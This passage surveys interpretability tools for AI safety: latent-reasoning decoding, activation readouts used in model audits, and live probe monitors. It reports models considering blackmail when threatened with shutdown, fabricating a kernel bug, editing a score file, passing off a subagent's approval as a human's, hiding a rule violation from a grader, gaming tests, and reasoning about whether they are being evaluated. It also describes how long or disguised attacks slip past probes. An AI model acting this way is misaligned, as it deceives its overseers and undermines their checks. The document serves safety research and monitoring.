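If a readout changes with the question as expected, it tracks the calculation, but this doesn't show that the model uses the value. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their evidence is correlational. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues tested causally whether a 1-billion-parameter CODI model uses such values. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth.

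The researchers replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when the other problems shared the intermediate value and fell when they didn't. The researchers also replaced the fifth vector with one for a different value. If they replaced the vector for 16 with one for 20, for example, the model should answer 28. The model gave the answer that fit the new value far more often than it did with a random vector, but only in a minority of cases, probably because the question still pointed to the original answer.

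To measure how much the latent vectors contribute on their own, Cywinski and colleagues averaged out the specific numbers in the question. This reduced accuracy from 55% to almost zero, and restoring the latent vectors brought it back to about 20%. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so the vectors seem to contribute mostly those values. The last two vectors were unnecessary, and replacing them with random ones did not reduce accuracy.

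The intermediate values were also readable on problems this model got wrong, so the link between decodability and correctness may not hold for every model and set of problems.

The order of the latent steps can mislead too. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set single latent steps to zero in models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured the effect on later steps. A step in written reasoning mostly affected the next one, but in latent reasoning the effects often skipped ahead, sometimes from an early step straight to the last. A transcript that lists the decoded steps in order may therefore wrongly suggest that each step depends on the one before it.

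### Flagging reliance on a hint

A monitor may not need the reasoning steps at all. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors on 1-billion-parameter models that wrote their reasoning, reasoned in latent steps or answered immediately. The prompt contained a hint, a user's guess at the answer that was always correct, and the monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Every model had extra training to exploit such hints.

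A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of reasoning. Monitors that read the written reasoning could match it in mathematics, because the equations often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. A monitor trained on decoded latent steps also matched the probe in mathematics, but not on common-sense questions, where many explanations can support the same answer. On questions from a new dataset, performance largely held up in mathematics but declined on common-sense questions. For this kind of monitoring, access to activations and the type of task mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

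### How far this carries over to ordinary models

An ordinary model has no positions set aside for unwritten reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding the same meaningless filler tokens to every question can improve a model's answers, which implies that the model does useful computation that the text doesn't show. It is unclear what the model computes at those tokens. In Coconut and CODI, by contrast, the experimenter knows where to look, how many steps there are and roughly what they should contain.

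Most of the latent reasoning models in these experiments have between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, and decoding succeeded on problems that take a few steps of arithmetic with small numbers. The ROT-13 model is much larger, but it writes all its reasoning down, so decoding it tests translation more than the recovery of unwritten steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn, as do Cywinski and colleagues, that models which learn latent reasoning without worked solutions in natural language may be harder to read.

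The check that changes a number in the question should carry over more easily because it needs neither latent steps nor a worked solution. For example, replacing 4 with 5 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 should change the Jacobian lens's readout for Claude Opus 4.5 from 21, 42 and 49 to 22, 44 and 51.

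## Reading activations in audits before release

Before a developer releases a model, auditors look for misbehaviour in test transcripts and try to find its cause. They can spend hours on one strange transcript, read any activation, rerun the model on a changed prompt and sometimes search its training data. They mostly use activation readouts to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

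Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, and the model's text doesn't reliably show this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of the institute's simulated interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment because early versions of Opus 4.6 so often stated that they suspected a test.

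### The blackmail scenario in reading order

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario from earlier safety research. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down later that day. The researchers read the J-lens at selected positions before the model had written anything.

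| Position, in reading order | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Early in the prompt | "fake", "fictional" |
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (for blackmail), "compromise", "scandal" |
| Closing tag of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| Announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| Timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
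| Last position before the model's turn | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

The words are good evidence that the model recognized the opportunity for blackmail. They also look like a plan taking shape, and Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last row as the model considering coercion. But the unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the words don't show whether it was weighing the option, about to reject it, or predicting what would happen in a story like this.

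### Removing the recognition of a test

To find out whether "fake" and "fictional" affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected 28 tokens, such as "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", that clearly referred to an artificial situation. All had appeared among the top 20 words somewhere in six versions of the prompt. The researchers removed these tokens' J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers and sampled 30 responses to each version.

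| | Unmodified | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The method partly explains the first row, because removing directions that promote these words makes it harder for the model to write "this is a test" even if it still suspects one. The second row is more informative because none of these words is about blackmail, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Recognizing the test was apparently one reason the model held back, but not the only one, because it still declined in the large majority of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation.

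The researchers may have removed more than suspicion. In about 52 of the unmodified runs, the model never stated that the scenario was a test, yet it attempted blackmail in none of them. At the rate seen in the altered runs, about four attempts would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 2%. Perhaps the model recognized the test in those runs without writing it down. Or perhaps the removal also damaged something else, such as the ability to think through hypothetical consequences, for which "scenario" and "simulate" may be useful. Removing 28 equally active but unrelated words would help separate these explanations.

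The 7% rate also does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in a real company. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says only that the original good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by the model's knowledge of the test.

Anthropic had also suppressed evaluation awareness in its audit of Opus 4.6, which modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts but had limited effects on other evaluations. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognize misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this second explanation should not be hard to test.

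### Fabricated bugs, edited scores and planted goals

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus ignored these results and reported made-up progress instead. As the model read the false results, the J-lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" from its activations, so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the top words changed to "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

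Gurnee and colleagues also read transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6:

- Asked to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, the model failed and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.
- Asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.
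- In a third case, it had a subagent approve its action and used the approval as if a human had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

In these cases the misconduct is visible in the transcript, and the readout mainly helps to locate where it began. Models with planted flaws allow a harder test, in which the prompts are ordinary and the responses show no sign of the flaw. The model that had learned to cheat on coding tests was trained in three stages, first on synthetic documents describing such cheats, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training. When asked for a function to validate credit-card numbers, the model had words such as "secretly" and "deliberately" in its readout after every stage, while a version without this training had "code" and "request".

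The words were already common after the first stage, before the model had practised any cheating. The signal grew stronger with practice and weaker with safety training. A readout like this can therefore reveal what a model has read about, whether or not the model does it. The signal was absent on prompts that didn't involve coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed it.

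### Diagnosing behaviour with natural language autoencoders

During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic also used verbalizers to investigate behaviour it couldn't explain. Their most useful result was linking replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the verbalizers' descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same early word where the descriptions first mentioned Russian, before the message mentioned vodka.

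In another case, the auditors rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the auditors suspected a deliberate lie. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the false report, not at the tokens before it. An attribution graph then suggested a more innocent cause, which was that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and this outweighed the 92 from the tool. The deception features became active afterwards, apparently because the model represented its report as false.

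An auditor who had relied on the word "deception" would have got the cause wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's text never mentioned a grader. The variable's name makes this motive plausible, but the verbalizer could also have inferred it from the name.

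### Measuring suspicion that the model doesn't state

To measure unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each token. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

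Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, the model counted as aware that it was being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive coding actions, where the model never stated any suspicion, and under 1% in conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never stated that it was being tested. Of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

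The rates are hard to interpret because one mention in 50 descriptions is enough to count. If mentions were independent, a 26% rate would require only about 0.6% of descriptions to refer to a test. On the blackmail scenario, however, the method found less awareness than the model's responses contained explicitly, because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short passage in a long response. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

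For SWE-bench, the judge also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognizing a well-known benchmark is different from suspecting a trap, and a verbalizer copied from Opus could recognize the benchmark itself from whatever text survives in the activation. Three checks address parts of this problem:

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the model towards or away from evaluation awareness | The rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations | The verbalizer may be reading the inserted direction itself |
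| Rewrite prompts to resemble real use | The rate was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise | The rewrite also removes clues that a verbalizer could guess from |
| Compare with a score based on the J-lens | The score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time | Both methods may respond to the same features of the text |

The J-lens score in the last row compares the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. It needs no trained verbalizer, so its agreement with the NLA is reassuring. The score also fell on all eleven sets of rewritten prompts, significantly on eight. But the NLA had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught two thirds of the flagged positions would also catch about 15% of the rest,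 or about 14,000 positions. An auditor could use the score to decide which passages to read first, but not to determine which ones show awareness.

Asking the model whether a transcript came from a test would take far fewer resources, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that, when asked, the model could notice clues it had missed while responding, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### Finding a planted goal without the training data

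An auditing game tests the whole investigation. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The target was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must establish that the target knows its odd habits exploit such biases, not just list the habits.

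Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about this game. It could exchange messages with the target, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. They trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the synthetic documents.

| Tools available to the auditor | Result |
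|---|---|
| NLA, no training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| Other tools, no training data | Won less than 3% of the time |
| Search of all training data | Adding an NLA raised the rate of wins |
| Search of the documents from the first stage only | Search alone worked well, and the NLA added nothing |

In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing that connected the habits. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

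At these rates, most investigations fail. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognize the correct report. The grading may also favour the NLA somewhat, because the researchers extended an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the invented study. Its descriptions of the study may sometimes have come from those weights instead of the activation. Either source would be enough for an auditor trying to discover the hidden goal, but an explanation of one particular response would have to come from the activation.

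The J-lens offers some evidence that the activations do contain the goal. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model from the same earlier research as the game's target. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model without the planted goal, and the logit lens returned neither. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list dominated by words like "assistant" and "bot", and might have noticed them only by comparing the two models.

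### Giving the J-lens to an automated auditor

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens as a tool for an automated auditor, using six Opus 4.6 transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had represented. Claude Opus 4.6 investigated each claim ten times with readouts from a single layer, and a judge scored its answers and evidence out of 10. The J-lens auditor performed about as well as one with an NLA on four of the six transcripts. It did modestly better than an auditor with a sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one.

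The J-lens did much worse on the other two transcripts. On the wrong-language case it scored 6.0, compared with 9.9 for the NLA, because no specifically Russian words appeared in the readout before "vodka". The feature for Russia suggests that the J-lens missed something real. On a case in which the model gave an even number because the prompt rewarded it, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the NLA 10.0. The readout contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the auditor called its evidence of evaluation awareness "suggestive but far from conclusive". That caution seems fair given three words of evidence, but it lowered the score because the answer key required a definite finding.

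The answer key came from the NLA study, so the test clearly favors the NLA. Nanda, quoted in a comment by Viswanath, doubts that NLAs are reliable enough to supply correct answers. The test gives stronger evidence that an automated auditor can work with word lists than it gives for ranking the tools by how accurately they read activations.

### Confirming a reading

Researchers chose most of these case studies because the readouts were striking, so the cases don't indicate how often an investigation succeeds. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda predicts that the J-lens will be moderately useful for generating hypotheses but will produce many false positives and miss important content. Nanda would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that almost no existing interpretability method is reliable enough to make such a failure surprising.

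Readers supply much of the interpretation of the word "fake". The researchers took it to mean that the model suspected a test in the blackmail scenario, that it had detected an attack in the search results, and that it intended to deceive in the kernel case. Each interpretation fits its transcript, but the researchers already knew what had happened. An audit scenario can be artificial and also involve a fabricated result, and "fake" could then refer to either.

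To test whether "fake" refers to the scenario or the bug, an auditor can vary the two separately. If the word still appears when the scenario is more realistic but the model still fabricates a bug, it probably refers to the bug. If it still appears when the model has found a genuine bug, it probably refers to the scenario. It helps to choose the words and positions before looking at the new readouts, and to count how often the same words appear in comparable transcripts where nothing went wrong.

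That would show what a word refers to, but not whether it influenced the action. In the macro case, an auditor could edit the description to remove the grader, then steer the model with the difference between the two versions just before it writes the misleading variable. If the model omits the variable more often than it does after random changes of the same size or edits taken from unrelated descriptions, concern about a grader probably helped produce the variable.

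## Monitoring activations while a model is in use

A live monitor has to score every conversation as it happens, using only a small, fixed amount of compute per token. It has no contrast prompt to compare with what the user wrote, the cases it is meant to catch are rare, and its builders have to set the alert threshold in advance. An auditor who finds "fake" in a readout, by contrast, can rewrite the prompt, rerun the model and spend an afternoon on one transcript. But a live monitor can raise an alert in time to prevent harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives automated safeguards and human review as possible responses to an alert.

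### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is true. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that are bad, r is the share of bad ones the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With events this rare, almost everything depends on f. Catching all 100 bad cases would raise the precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lowering f to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alerts, so 47% of alerts are true. For nine alerts in ten to be true, f has to be about 0.001%, or one harmless conversation in 100,000.

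False alarm rates as low as 0.01% are hard to measure. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 harmless conversations would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to set a threshold by. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a monitor must be tested on about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and the conclusion holds only for traffic that resembles the test set.

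### Linear and attention probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h(t) by a learned weight and adds up the results:

P(harmful at token t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a probe for Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It detects exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it reads the activations of all layers at once. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

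The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. If two conversations start with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the score before σ over 16 tokens, which gives z̄(t), and weighting each token's contribution to the training loss:

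weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s)), summed over all scored tokens s

Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, because a single flag stops the response. Dropping either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

An attention probe also learns which tokens matter. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained several versions to find requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They pass each activation through a small network to get y(t), then compute

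score = Σ α(t) v · y(t), with α(t) = exp(q · y(t)) / Σ exp(q · y(s))

where q and v are learned. The full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

A long prompt can defeat both designs, because harmless tokens dilute the signal. In an invented example, an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. An attention probe gives each attack token 403 times the weight of any other token. The first two columns of numbers below show each design's score when the prompt contains 100 other tokens and when it contains a million. The last two show how many real attacks each design missed in tests by Kramár and colleagues, who placed some of the attacks in very long stretches of code.

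| Probe | Example score, 100 other tokens | Example score, a million other tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 2.0 | −1.0 | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 5.0 | −0.8 | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, keeping the highest | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The researchers trained all three probes on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well cut its misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Using only the highest window's score takes much less compute, although a long harmless prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The windowed probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average flagged 13.6% of them, compared with 1.0% of harmless short prompts, so a threshold that works on short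 prompts can produce many more false alarms on long ones.

### Calling a stronger reader

A cascade runs a probe on every input, then runs a language model, which takes more compute, only on inputs where the probe's score is high or inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Anthropic's version sends every exchange that scores above a single threshold to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

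In the example with a million conversations, suppose the probe's threshold catches 98 of the 100 bad ones, along with 5% of the harmless ones. The stronger reader then reads about 50,000 conversations. If it flags 92% of the bad ones among them and 0.2% of the harmless ones, the cascade produces 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. That matches a single monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the reader on every conversation.

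The 0.2% in this calculation is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the reader are the ones the probe already flagged, and the reader may flag them for the same reasons. A cascade therefore works best when its stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers did.

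### Error and cost in production

Anthropic tested its cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Paid testers also tried to find prompts that got past the cascade. The last column counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

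| System | Compute, relative to the previous system | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

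Compute use falls about fortyfold compared with the single exchange classifier, which is the most certain result here. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but the chance of finding at most one would still be about 12%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were justified.

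Google DeepMind's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues compared their preferred probe, the windowed one, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts as a classifier:

| Measure | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
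| Missed attacks, long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results that probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cascade that sent only 8% of prompts to Flash did better than either stage alone, though the margins of error are wide. The cascade matters in practice because a 0.7% false-alarm rate means 7,000 false alerts per million ordinary prompts. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in production for Gemini.

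### Detecting reward hacking

Both production systems look for misuse by users. A monitor for the model's own misconduct is harder to build because developers have fewer confirmed examples to train it on. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

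Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Besides exploiting tests, its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem. Someone monitoring for sabotage would probably want to separate the last two from tampering with a grader.

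To find the signal, the researchers took simple synthetic code examples and subtracted one average activation from another:

v = average of h over hacking examples − average of h over honest examples

They then searched internet text for passages with strong activity along v. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test, and another described a network that converted aerial photographs into street maps and hid information in the maps for later use. Neither passage looks like the synthetic code, so v seems to represent something as general as gaming a measure.

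The same evidence suggests that the monitor could raise false alarms. Those passages activate the direction because they are about cheating, even though a model that reads them isn't cheating. An agent that reviews someone else's code for test exploits might activate it too. The J-lens had a similar problem with the model that had so far only read about cheating on coding tests. A good test set for these probes would include many honest tasks that involve discussing or fixing hacks.

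Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. How useful they are elsewhere also depends on how common hacking is. If a monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of its alerts would be correct if half of all attempts were hacks, but under 1% would be if one in 10,000 were.

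The probes could still be useful for finding broken training environments that encourage hacking, which is one of the uses Goodfire proposes. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts in each environment. With the same error rates, the probes would flag about 10 attempts in an environment without hacking and about 55 in one where 5% of attempts are hacks. The developer could easily tell these environments apart without knowing which flags are right.

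A probe can do all of this even if its direction doesn't cause the hacking. To test whether it does, an experimenter could subtract v while the model works on a task it usually hacks, then compare the hacking rate with the rate after subtracting a random direction of the same size. A signal can also appear too late to help prevent an action, though it can still support an alert. In Anthropic's audit of the rigged code tool, for example, the deception features became active too late to have caused the false report.

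### Probes against readers of the text

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine hard tasks for methods that analyse chains of thought. In the seven main tasks, the method has to choose between two answers, such as whether a model is about to stop reasoning. The score is

score = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that always answers "yes" scores 0. The researchers compared a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the text, three kinds of probe, and GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought, with or without examples. They tested each method on data like its training data and on unfamiliar data.

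On unfamiliar data, the probes and the word-frequency classifier each averaged slightly higher than every version of GPT-5.2, although the averages cover only seven tasks. The word-frequency classifier and the attention probe scored clearly above chance. The best of these trained methods beat the best GPT-5.2 version on six of the full set of nine tasks.

One of the largest gaps between probes and GPT-5.2 came from predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues had Qwen continue from each point 50 times and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. Probes trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics ranked a stopping point above a non-stopping one more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored below chance, mainly because it predicted that nearly every chain of thought would end soon. Even after the researchers tuned a threshold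 on its stated confidence, it predicted an ending in 93% of unfamiliar cases, and only half of them were about to end.

The other large gap was on a task where a user keeps telling Gemma 3 27B that its answer to a simple question is wrong, and the method has to predict whether Gemma will use a command to delete itself in its next response.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the trained methods on several other tasks, most clearly when predicting a model's follow-up response on unfamiliar data. On a task about atypical answers, most methods performed close to chance.

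These results are weaker evidence for reading activations than they first appear. Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short because they wanted to measure progress beyond reading the text. But the word-frequency classifier, which doesn't use activations, was among the best methods, so the text contained useful evidence that GPT-5.2 didn't use. Training on labelled examples therefore probably explains much of the probes' lead. Before building a probe, it makes sense to check whether a simple text classifier trained on the same labels does as well.

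### What an alert tells a reviewer

Probes, vocabulary lenses and verbalizers differ in what they cost and in what a person learns from an alert.

| | Probe | Vocabulary lens | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in live use | Close to zero | One matrix multiplication per layer and token, plus the word scores; close to zero for a few chosen words | About 500 generated tokens per activation for an NLA; a few words per question for an oracle |
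| Labelled examples | Needed for each behaviour | Not needed to build the lens | Not needed for an NLA; oracles train partly on questions with known answers |
| What the reviewer gets | A score, possibly for each token | Words, without the relations between them | Sentences, often with some invented details |
| Causal support | None until someone steers along the direction | Built from measured effects; word swaps changed 54% to 70% of answers in two-step tests | Editing a description sometimes changes the output, but controls weaken several examples |

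The second row covers only building the tools. To set an alert threshold for any of them, a developer still needs labelled examples, including many harmless ones.

Lenses may have the most room to improve without becoming slower. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The combined lens is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to run than the J-lens. It recovered unstated intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

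The compute a verbalizer needs suggests using it last. If an NLA described ten activations in each of the 50,000 conversations that the example cascade passes on, it would generate 250 million tokens. For the 190 final alerts, it would generate fewer than a million. In audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check hypotheses from their NLAs, but a reviewer who has to clear 190 alerts won't have time to do that for each one. A fluent description could also make a false alert more convincing than a bare score would.

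### What the laboratories plan

OpenAI already uses activation probes as the first layer, layer 0, of its internal monitoring (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The later layers are a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Developers also have to be careful about how they use alerts in training, because training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less reliable (Hu, Ward and colleagues, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026).

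Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely. It now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). This includes white-box monitoring, which reads activations directly. The main reason is concern that monitors which read only text will catch less. Lindsey cites OpenAI's findings on Astra and the fact that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Other reasons for the change include the growing need to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and the need to anticipate how training will shape models' alignment.

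Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress with experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recommends tasks that researchers can test on today's models and names Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The Gemini probes fit this approach well because they are useful if they catch attacks at an acceptable cost, even when nobody knows how Gemini computes the directions they read.

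There is less evidence that activation monitoring catches misconduct by models than that it catches misuse by people. Paid testers can attack a weapons classifier for 1,700 hours and count how many attacks succeed. Researchers can't produce genuine, unprompted deception by a model in comparable quantities, so they have to estimate a monitor's recall on such cases from models trained to misbehave or from a small number of real incidents. AISI also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.
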